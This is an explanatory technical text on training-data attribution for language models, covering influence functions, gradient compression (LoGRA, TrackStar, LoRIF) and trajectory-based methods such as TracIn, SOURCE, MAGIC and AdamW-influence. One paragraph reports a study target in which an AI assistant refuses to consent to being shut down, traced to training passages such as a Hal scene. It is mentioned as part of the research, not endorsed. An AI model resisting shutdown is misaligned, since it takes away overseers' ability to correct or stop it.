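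Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with the PBRF rather than with retraining. They approximated the PBRF by minimizing its objective with many Adam steps. For a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA and ran much faster. It also correlated better than the gradient dot product. They then applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but could not repeat the comparison for those models.

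They also used only the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of a model's parameters, and not the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in these two kinds of layer. Leaving out attention, which held a quarter of those parameters, lowered the accuracy score moderately, from 0.612 to 0.523. The loss may differ in large models.

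With EK-FAC, the curvature no longer takes most of the compute. Computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model, and a simple program would have to repeat this for each new target. Grosse and colleagues tried using keyword search to pick 10,000 candidates per target, but this misses influential passages that share no words with the target. They also tried processing many targets together, compressing each corrected target gradient to rank 32 by replacing each layer's matrix with the product of two thin matrices. For the 768-by-768 layer, this cuts the storage to a twelfth. Hundreds of target gradients then fit in memory at once, so the program can compare each passage's gradient with all of them before discarding it. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the compression changed the scores very little.

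Grosse and colleagues searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their targets, a small part of the pretraining corpus. Estimated effects above 0.1 nats were rare, and no sequence reached 1 nat for any of the eight targets whose distributions they plotted. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the target. They infer that the models learned these responses from many texts rather than a few.

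The top sequences also changed with model size. One target was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were mostly unrelated in meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a crew parts from Hal, their ship's computer. At every scale, however, sequences had almost no influence if they mentioned the target's answer before the subject of its prompt.

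### Compressing the passages' gradients

Batching helps only with targets chosen beforehand. Stored gradients could be reused for later targets, but a full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 gigabytes in 32-bit format, so storing one for each passage in C4 would take about 12 million terabytes.

Random projection shortens the gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. Each entry of the result is a random mixture of all the original entries. On average, the dot product of two shortened gradients equals that of the originals, and the error shrinks as the number of entries in the shortened gradients grows. However, the random matrix can be bigger than the gradient. Shortening the 768-by-768 layer's gradient to 4,096 entries takes a matrix of 2.4 billion numbers.

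LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a small random matrix to each side of the layer's gradient, $W$:

$$\tilde W = P_{\text{out}}\, W\, P_{\text{in}}^\top$$

If each small matrix reduces 768 dimensions to 64, the result also has 4,096 entries, but the two matrices together contain only 98,304 numbers. The program never has to form the full gradient, because it can shorten the vectors $a$ and $b$ for each token before multiplying them. LoGRA then calculates the Gauss-Newton matrix from the shortened gradients, which makes the matrix small enough to invert layer by layer. Chang and colleagues note that the projection is equivalent to one in the paper that introduced TracIn.

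LoGRA and similar methods calculate this matrix from the gradients of the actual training text, while EK-FAC uses tokens drawn from the model's predictions. Grosse and colleagues warn that the version based on actual tokens has less favourable mathematical properties. However, it takes less computation because the program already has those gradients.

### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues combined projection with several other corrections in TrackStar, the method behind the retrieval results on their 8-billion-parameter model. It turns every text $z$ into a vector

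$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V}$$

and scores a passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the target's:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is a sum over the text's tokens and covers all the parameters except the token embeddings. If the target has a prompt, the sum includes only the tokens of its answer.

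$V$ is the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, and dividing a gradient by $\sqrt V$ rescales each parameter's entry as in training. Both texts' gradients are divided this way, so their dot product contains $1/V$, which amounts to using $V$ as a Hessian without interactions between parameters. An Adam update would divide by $\sqrt V$ only once, so this correction is closer to an influence function than to the effect of a single training step.

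$P$ is a two-sided random projection that reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. These are divided into 16 blocks of 4,096, with one block for the attention layers and one for the multilayer perceptrons at each of eight depths in the network.

$R$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the shortened gradients. TrackStar multiplies each text's shortened gradient by $R^{-1/2}$, so the dot product of two texts' gradients contains $R^{-1}$. It calculates $R$ as a weighted average of two matrices, one from the training passages and one from the targets, with a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 on the targets. Including the targets reduces the weight of what their gradients have in common, such as the effect of the wording shared by all prompts about a person's birthplace. Without this, many top passages merely resemble the form of the prompt.

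Finally, dividing by the lengths of the vectors removes the advantage of passages with large gradients. The table gives tail-patch scores, in percentage points, for different combinations, using passages retrieved from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

| Corrections | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.35 |
| Unit length | +0.65 |
| Unit length and $V$ | +0.71 |
| Unit length and $R$ from training passages | +0.85 |
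| Unit length, $V$ and $R$ from training passages | +0.87 |
| TrackStar, with the mixed $R$ | +0.90 |

Setting the vectors to unit length made the most difference, and $V$ added little once $R$ was used. In the search of C4, where passages vary more in length, unit length raised the score from 0.04 to 1.95, and the mixed $R$ raised it to 2.11. Chang and colleagues found the gain from unit length surprising, because a passage with a large gradient should move the model further in a training step. They suggest that the corrections remove noise from the scores.

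However, because the vectors have unit length, two passages whose vectors point in the same direction get the same score even if one has ten times the effect of the other. A TrackStar score is therefore useful for ranking passages, but it does not estimate the removal effect in nats, and the scores of several passages do not add up to their combined effect.

TrackStar searched all 160 billion tokens of C4 for thousands of targets. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores were still improving when the vectors reached 65,536 numbers each, so longer vectors would probably have worked better, but Chang and colleagues had reached the limit of their computer memory.

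### LoRIF

Li and colleagues designed LoRIF to make longer vectors practical. In their tests, loading stored gradients took up 96% of LoGRA's search time. LoRIF approximates each layer's shortened gradient as the product of a column and a row, $uv^\top$, so a 64-by-64 matrix is stored as 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Using more columns and rows would make the approximation more accurate, but a larger projection improved the results more for the same storage.

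The curvature matrix is a further obstacle, since its size grows with the square of the projection's. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are largest overall. If $v_k$ is one of these directions and $\sigma_k^2$ is the sum of the squared gradients along it, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\,g_q\cdot g_z \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda}\,(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)\right]$$

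This is the ordinary dot product minus most of what the two texts share with the rest of the corpus. When $\sigma_k^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the fraction is close to 1 and direction $k$ contributes almost nothing to the score. Directions outside the top $r$ count in full.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 232,585 training sequences. They trained models on 100 random halves of the data and measured how well the summed scores of each half predicted the order of the models' losses, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

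| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage (GiB) | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 0.214 | 144 | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, one column and row | 0.207 | 17 | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 | 20 hours |

The dot product and LoGRA used projections of the same size, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.312 is strong evidence that the curvature correction helps predict the results of retraining. EK-FAC was the most accurate but took 20 hours, because it must recompute the passages' gradients for each batch of targets.

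Retraining the larger models would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues used tail-patch scores instead, taking one training step on a batch of top-ranked passages. They ran the search for 1,000 targets on each model.

| Model | Method | Tail-patch score (%) | Storage (GiB) | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | Gradient dot product | 0.411 | 1,639 | 781 |
| Olmo3-7B | LoGRA | 0.546 | 1,639 | 782 |
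| Olmo3-7B | LoRIF, same projection | 0.495 | 81 | 36 |
| Olmo3-7B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.986 | 647 | 470 |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 0.177 | 1,815 | 1,088 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 0.262 | 334 | 223 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger projection | 0.391 | 1,335 | 844 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF used a twentieth of LoGRA's storage and scored slightly lower when both used the same projection. LoRIF's advantage comes from using some of the saved storage for a larger projection.

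Li and colleagues used Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, which was the largest they knew of in training data attribution as of January 2026. But they searched only the data from the last stage of its training, which was 3.8 million examples cut to 512 tokens each, or at most about 2 billion tokens. TrackStar's model was about a ninth of the size, but its search covered an entire pretraining corpus. LoRIF still has to compute every passage's gradient once, which can take nearly as much computation as training the model.

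### Selecting parts of the model

Random projection is designed to preserve the full gradient, which is worthwhile only if the full gradient is the best basis for comparison. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether it is, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters divided into 113 components, such as the query matrix of one attention layer. For each of 988 fine-tuning examples, they wrote a variant and checked whether, among five candidates, its gradient was most similar to the original's. They then built up a set of components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy on this test.

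When the variants were paraphrases, the full gradient found the original in 99.3% of cases, and the best selection, which used less than 5% of the parameters, found it in 99.8%. When the model had written its own answer to a paraphrased prompt, the full gradient succeeded in 21.8% of cases, close to the 20% expected by chance, and a small selection reached about 36%. Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost perfectly for the paraphrases, so its errors there came from the full gradient rather than from the compression. The selection took about 4 hours of computing, while projecting to 1% of the original size took 158 hours, or an estimated 53 with stored gradients.

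Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the components on the same examples they used to measure accuracy, so the 36% is probably higher than the selection would achieve on new examples. They also compared gradients by cosine similarity, without a Hessian. Some of the components that made the full gradient worse may contain mainly shared directions, which a curvature correction would already have reduced. If so, selection would add less to a method like LoRIF than it did to plain cosine similarity.

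## Following the effect through the rest of training

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a passage from the whole corpus, regardless of when the model trained on it, but in a real run the timing matters. If a passage appears at step 1,000 of 100,000, the remaining 99,000 updates act on the change it made to the parameters. That change may mostly last or almost disappear, as it did for the inserted passage that Speck and Shepard's models had forgotten by the end of training. The single-step removal effect measures how much of the passage's effect remains after those later updates.

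Several methods estimate this effect from records of the original run, so that no passage needs its own replay.

### How later updates change the shift

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived the formula behind most of these methods. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which is plain gradient descent on randomly chosen batches. Suppose each batch contains $B$ passages and the update uses their average gradient. The replay leaves passage $z$ out of the batch at step $s$ but still divides by $B$. Immediately afterwards, the replay's parameters differ from the original ones by

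$$\delta_{s+1} = \theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\, g_z$$

At the next step, both runs train on the same batch but start from different parameters, so their gradients differ. To first order the difference is $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

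where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the shift by another matrix of this kind. The last step is to take the dot product with the target's gradient at the end of training:

$$\log p_{\theta_T}(q) - \log p_{\theta'_T}(q) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\; g_q^\top\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\; g_z$$

The passage's gradient comes from step $s$, and the target's comes from the finished model. Hara and colleagues call the shift in the parameters the SGD-influence of the passage.

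With a single parameter, each matrix is a number, $1-\eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature. If $\eta h$ is 0.05, each step multiplies the shift by 0.95, so less than half of it remains after 14 steps and 0.6% after 100. The shift shrinks because the later batches pull the parameter towards the value that minimises their loss, whether or not the passage was in the training data. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, the factor is 0.9995, and 95% of the shift remains after 100 steps.

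Later training steps can reverse the ranking of two passages. In the previous section's example, the curvature was 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the dot products with the target were 6 for passage A and 1 for passage B. At a learning rate of 0.0005, each later step multiplies A's dot product by 0.95 and B's by 0.9995. B overtakes A after 36 steps, and after 100 steps A's value is 0.036 and B's is 0.95.

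A shift can also grow where the curvature is negative, because the factor is then greater than 1. A factor of 1.05 multiplies the shift by 131 over 100 steps. The shift also grows if the learning rate is so large that $\eta h$ exceeds 2, because each update then overshoots by more than the distance it was correcting.

We can check the formula on the two identical passages from the earlier two-parameter model. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first copy raises the target's log-probability by 0.049 nats when the model trains on it. Training only on the second copy lowers the final log-probability by 0.042 nats, and the formula gives 0.041. At a learning rate of 2, the first copy's immediate effect is 0.380 nats, but removing it lowers the final log-probability by only 0.059. The formula gives 0.130, which accounts for most of the drop from 0.380 to 0.059 but is still more than twice the true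 figure.

Hara and colleagues avoid multiplying these matrices together, which would be impossible for a large model. Their algorithm sets a vector $u$ to the target's gradient at the end of the run, then works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it takes the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of every passage in that step's batch, then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. A program can compute $H_t u$ without forming the Hessian $H_t$. One backward sweep therefore scores the whole corpus for one target, and a passage that appears several times gets the sum of its scores.

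The sweep needs the parameters from every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters in 32-bit format, saving them over a run of 100,000 steps would take 3.2 petabytes.

The theory also gives little assurance that the estimates are accurate over long runs. Hara and colleagues prove a firm limit on the error for strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum. For other losses, including those of neural networks, their limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues prove a limit that does not depend on the number of steps, but they assume a learning rate that shrinks as the run gets longer and make other simplifications.

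### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues introduced TracIn in 2020. Its sum of gradient dot products from saved checkpoints leaves out the matrices altogether:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_k \eta_k\; g_q(\theta_k)\cdot g_z(\theta_k)$$

Both gradients come from the same checkpoint, so each term approximates a one-step effect at that point in training. If one could add up these terms for every passage at every step, the total would be close to the target's whole gain in log-probability during the run. TracIn thus describes when the target became more probable and which passages the model was training on at the time.

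TracIn does not estimate how the final model would differ without a passage. If later training erases what the model learned from a passage, that passage keeps its full positive score, and the passages that erased the learning get negative scores. In the example above, A's score is six times B's no matter how many updates follow. A passage also scores highly if it helped while the target was still improbable, even if hundreds of later texts would have taught the model the same thing.

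### Data Value Embedding

Wang and colleagues keep the matrices but replace the curvature with something they can record during training. Their method, Data Value Embedding, uses a version of the Gauss-Newton approximation in which each batch's Hessian is the average of $g_{z'}g_{z'}^\top$ over its passages $z'$. The product then turns into a sum over later passages. With averaged batch gradients, the embedding of a passage from step $s$ is

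$$e_s(z) = \frac{\eta_s}{B}\Big[\,g_z - \sum_{t>s}\;\sum_{z'\in B_t}(g_{z'}\cdot g_z)\; e_t(z')\Big]$$

and its estimated effect on any target is $g_q\cdot e_s(z)$. The embeddings from the last step are simply scaled gradients, and the program works backwards from there.

The subtraction shows why an effect fades. The model learns some of the same things from a later passage with a similar gradient, so it would have learned them even without the earlier passage. Suppose copies of one passage appear in successive batches, and $\eta/B$ times the squared length of its gradient is 0.05. If the gradient stays the same, each later copy removes 5% of the first copy's remaining effect, and after a hundred later copies 0.6% of the effect is left. An influence function computed on the final model would give all the copies the same score.

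Because the embedding does not depend on the target, one stored vector per passage can be reused for every later question. On Pythia-410M, a language model that Wang and colleagues trained on 1% of the Pile, Data Value Embedding calculated and stored embeddings for 668 passages per second. It records gradients while the model trains, whereas LoGRA processed only 42 passages per second because it had to compute every passage's gradient again on the final model. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, each method used about 170 gigabytes of storage. Data Value Embedding saves computation but loses some accuracy, because it compresses the gradients, treats each layer separately and assumes plain gradient descent.

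In the Pythia run, the average influence per batch, divided by the learning rate, was very high for a brief period at the start, then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the low middle stretch to the many similar passages that came later. The first batches had much larger gradients, so they kept more influence than the middle batches even after losing most of it.

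They then tested whether the phases could guide data selection. Choosing better batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout training, and it reduced the computation for selection more than fivefold. This result supports the broad pattern but doesn't show that the scores of individual passages are right.

Another experiment trained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia articles. The target was an exact copy of one training passage, about a military video game. After the second and third passes, that training passage had the highest score. After the first pass, a passage about the history of a war ranked above it, because the video game passage had appeared in the low-influence stretch.

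### SOURCE

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. If a segment has $K$ steps with the same learning rate and Hessian, the product of its matrices is $(I-\eta H)^K$. The passage could have appeared at any of these steps. With $N$ passages in the corpus, it has a chance of $B/N$ of being in each batch, and adding up the effects over the segment gives an average removal effect of

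$$\frac{1}{N}\; g_q^\top\,\big[\,I-(I-\eta H)^K\,\big]\,H^{-1} g_z$$

SOURCE is based on a formula of this kind. When $K$ is very large and the curvature is positive, the bracket approaches $I$ and the formula becomes the influence function, which contains the inverse Hessian. The influence function therefore describes the limit of long training on a fixed loss, and the bracket corrects for a run that stops earlier.

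The correction can be large. Without the factor $1/N$, the influence function gives 0.06 for passage A and 1 for passage B. After a 100-step segment at a learning rate of 0.0005, the formula gives 0.060 for A and 0.049 for B, because the model has had little time to learn along the flat direction. After 10,000 steps, B's score is 0.99.

The method requires only a few checkpoints and one curvature estimate for each segment. But it averages over the order of passages within a segment, so it cannot show that the same text had a larger effect near the segment's end than at its beginning.

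### MAGIC

MAGIC computes the effect of later updates without approximating the curvature. Ilyas and Engstrom give every training passage a weight, which is 1 if the passage counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The target's final loss is then a function $f$ of all the weights. Its derivative with respect to them, called the metagradient, is a gradient through the entire training process. The estimated effect of removing a set of passages $S$ is

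$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The backward sweep of Hara and colleagues computes the same derivative for plain gradient descent. MAGIC extends this sweep to Adam by carrying the optimizer's running averages backwards along with the parameters. It also avoids storing every step by using an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed.

The derivative is the same whichever passages an investigator wants to remove. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one metagradient therefore gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data. But each target needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a thousand targets would take as much computation as several thousand training runs.

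Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, retraining with the same seed and comparing the predicted losses with the actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples, and 0.96 for an image classifier. The best earlier method reached 0.25 on the image classifier, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which are designed to predict the average over seeds rather than the outcome of one run. Unlike the earlier methods' predictions, MAGIC's were also the right size in absolute terms.

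The only approximation left is the straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0. This explains why the accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. The straight line is accurate only if small changes in these weights don't change the derivative abruptly. Ordinary Adam fails this condition because the slope of $\sqrt{v}$ becomes infinite as $v$ approaches zero. Adding a small constant under the root helps, as does starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps.

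These precautions were not enough for a full pretraining run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used MAGIC to attribute their predictions on new arithmetic problems. For a model with 86 million parameters, the vector that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At that rate, a vector with a starting length of about 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps. The run had 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

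Limiting the vector's length during the backward sweep made all the scores finite, but they still did not predict the results of retraining. The correlations were 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance with only 12 retrained models per seed.

Correlations were much higher over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues attributed only the 100 steps after each of four checkpoints. The median correlation was 0.86 at one checkpoint and 0.99 at the other three. For the smaller model, at 256 passages per step, the median was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. These stretches started from partly trained models, so a trained starting point is not enough to make a long derivative reliable. Lee and colleagues varied both batch size and run length across their experiments and do not single out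 either as the main cause.

Lee and colleagues also scored the same passages with gradient dot products from the checkpoint at the start of each window. The correlation of these scores with retraining ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same subsets. Even over 100 steps or fewer, ignoring the later updates lost almost all the information about which passages mattered. This is a reason for caution about TracIn, although TracIn uses several checkpoints rather than one. They had planned to test SOURCE as well, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit while still preparing its first segment.

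A score that is accurate for one training run may be uninformative about another. When Lee and colleagues kept the same passages but changed the batch size, the optimizer or the damping, the correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Broad patterns were more stable. For instance, worked arithmetic examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages.

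### Three classes of error

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of these methods into three classes. Config-level errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one the developers used, with another optimizer, batch order or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations in the calculation, mainly from treating the effect of a change as linear. System-level errors, which occur even in an actual replay, come from rounding and from graphics processors that give slightly different results each time.

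Batch order and learning rates are easy to get right because a training log contains them, but the optimizer is harder to account for. Hara and colleagues' formula and Data Value Embedding both assume plain gradient descent, so Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence.

It follows three shifts instead of one, because leaving out a passage also changes the optimizer's running averages. Let $\delta$ be the shift in the parameters, $\mu$ the shift in the average of gradients, and $\nu$ the shift in the average of squared gradients. Without the correction for averages that start at zero, the steps after the removal are

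$$\mu_t = \beta_1\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)H_t\delta_t$$

$$\nu_t = \beta_2\nu_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot H_t\delta_t$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta_t - \eta_t\,(D_t\mu_t - S_t\nu_t)$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much of each old average the optimizer keeps, $\lambda$ sets how strongly it shrinks the weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor $2g_t$ appears because the second average contains squares. $D_t$ and $S_t$ are diagonal matrices that describe how the update responds to a small change in each average.

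The first average delays the passage's push on the parameters. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and nothing else changing, half of the push takes seven steps to arrive. The plain formula applies all of it at once and also leaves out the rescaling of each parameter.

AdamW-influence takes about three times as much memory and computation as the plain version. It can't use random projection, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and a projection mixes them. Deng and colleagues instead calculate scores from several random subsets of the parameters and average the results.

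### How well AdamW-influence works

To test the scores, Deng and colleagues replayed training runs with one passage missing from one step. They did this for 50 randomly chosen passages in each language-model experiment. They then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects, averaged over 256 test texts. They continued training GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 512 instruction examples from the Alpaca dataset. The step counts in the table follow from the amounts of data and the batch sizes.

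| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 sequences of 128 tokens | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, 512 sequences of 128 tokens | 48 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 512 sequences of 256 tokens | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, 512 sequences of 256 tokens | 48 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.420 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens | 96 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
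| GPT-2, 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens | 96 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in every row. The improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer used in training, so AdamW-influence isn't better in general. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula reached a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence reached only 0.047.

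The correlations also show how quickly accuracy can fall. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, doubling the number of GPT-2 sequences, and with it the number of steps, reduced the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. Llama's correlation of 0.276 is too low to rank individual passages reliably, even though the run had only 64 steps, less than a thousandth of the length of a pretraining run. Its learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, so the run would have ended before the rate reached the value in the table.

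The plain formula in these tests is the efficient version from Data Value Embedding, so its low correlations also give some reason to doubt the three phases that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia-410M. They checked their scores against the effects of actually removing training data only on a small digit classifier trained with plain gradient descent. However, averages over many batches may be accurate even when the scores of single passages are not, and the data-selection experiment suggests that the phases are at least partly real.

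### Learning rate and remaining steps

After correcting for the optimizer, Deng and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining error on a digit classifier came from estimating the final parameters, and very little from converting the parameter shift into a change in loss. The estimation error depended on the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run.

The reason is easiest to see for plain gradient descent. The formula treats the gradient as changing in proportion to the shift, which leaves out a term proportional to the square of the shift. Each update multiplies that term by the learning rate $\eta$. Since the shift is itself proportional to $\eta$, each later step adds an error of order $\eta^3$ to an effect of order $\eta$. Over $n$ steps, the error relative to the effect is of order $n\eta^2$.

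Halving the learning rate for the same number of steps thus cuts the relative error to about a quarter, while doubling the number of steps doubles the error. This holds only while the shift stays about the same size. If later updates amplify the shift, the errors grow with it. AdamW adds another source of error because its update is not proportional to the gradient.

The experiments on digit classifiers fit this account. The error in the estimated parameters was larger at higher learning rates and smaller for passages closer to the end of the run. In the last few steps, AdamW-influence ranked the passages within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues tried. Lee and colleagues found that MAGIC, which does not approximate curvature, was also less accurate for passages farther from the end of the run. More exact curvature is therefore unlikely to solve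 the problem for long runs.

### Estimating the error without retraining

A low correlation in one test does not reveal which passages have unreliable scores. Deng and colleagues derived a rough measure of this from the second-order part that the linear formula leaves out. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, its size is about

$$|r_{t,i}| \sim \eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t\delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

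where $\hat v$ is the optimizer's average of squared gradients. The first term covers the bending of the loss, and the second covers AdamW's division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$. The proxy for a passage's error is the sum of these terms over the rest of the run.

Everything in the formula comes from the original run. AdamW-influence already tracks $\delta_t$, the optimizer already stores $\hat v$, and $H_t\delta_t$ takes one extra calculation per step. The proxy measures how far the estimated shift goes into the region where the linear formula becomes inaccurate, so there is no need to run a replay to see where it would have ended.

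Deng and colleagues compared the proxy with the real error for 4,992 images of digits in each of four training runs, and found rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy leaves out constant factors and the way later steps transform earlier errors, so it can identify the least reliable scores but cannot give an error bar in nats for any of them. It also measures error in the parameters, and an example with a large parameter error might still have an accurate score for a particular target. Whether the proxy works as well for language models is an open question.

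### Looking a few steps ahead

If accuracy falls with distance, an investigator can follow the effect for only $K$ steps instead of to the end of training. With $K=0$, the score is the immediate effect of the update. A larger $K$ includes more of the ways later training changes that effect, but also more error. Deng and colleagues used such scores to choose training data during the run, keeping the passages in each batch that they estimated would be most useful $K$ steps later.

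On a digit classifier, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, as the error analysis predicts. Because 25 was the largest $K$ tested, the true optimum at 0.0001 may be higher.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on a selected half of a set of instruction data and measured perplexity on test questions, where lower is better. Perplexity was 1.886 when they selected data with AdamW-influence two steps ahead. Over a complete earlier run, AdamW-influence gave 1.957 and TracIn gave 2.152. These last two methods differ only in how they score passages, so the gap between them is evidence that following the effect and modelling the optimizer helps. The advantage of looking only two steps ahead is harder to interpret, because that method also selected data for the model as it was at the time rather than for an earlier copy.

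### Progress towards the final parameters

All these methods need a target text. The score in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* does not, because it measures progress towards a fixed destination, which Nishida and colleagues take to be the final parameters, $\theta_T$. If $\Delta_t$ is the whole update at step $t$ and $\Delta_{t,z}$ is the passage's part of it, the score is

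$$2\,\Delta_{t,z}\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_t) - \Delta_{t,z}\cdot\Delta_t$$

The first term is large when the passage pushes towards the destination, and the second penalises the size of the step. The scores in a batch add up to the reduction in squared distance. Suppose the destination is 4 units away and one passage supplies the whole update. A step of 1 unit straight towards the destination reduces the squared distance from 16 to 9, so the passage scores 7. A step of 1 unit sideways increases the squared distance from 16 to 17, so the passage scores −1.

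Developers rarely save the parameters at every step, so Nishida and colleagues use the nearest earlier checkpoint and calculate each passage's update as if the model had trained with plain gradient descent. They checked the checkpoint approximation on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model by repeating three stretches of its training. The correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 around step 10,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000. The approximation improves because the parameters move less between checkpoints later in training.

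They applied the method to 18 versions of the Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints each. For the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the average score was highest around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of passages pushed the model away from its final state, but near the end 8–10% did. Part of this pattern follows from how the score is defined, because the distance to the final state shrinks to zero and the direction toward it depends on fewer and fewer updates.

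The kinds of text that scored highly also changed. Early in training, scientific and computing texts were common among the lowest 5% of scores. Later they became more common among the highest, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. Passages that a larger Pythia model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training, when the hardest fifth made up about 25% of the total normalized score, compared with 20% early on.

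The shift from literature to science was similar across random seeds, but less so across model sizes. In the two smallest models, the share of scientific texts among the lowest scores rose towards the end instead of falling. When Nishida and colleagues replaced the destination with target texts from particular subjects and used TracIn-style dot products, the results varied by subject and did not consistently show the same shift.

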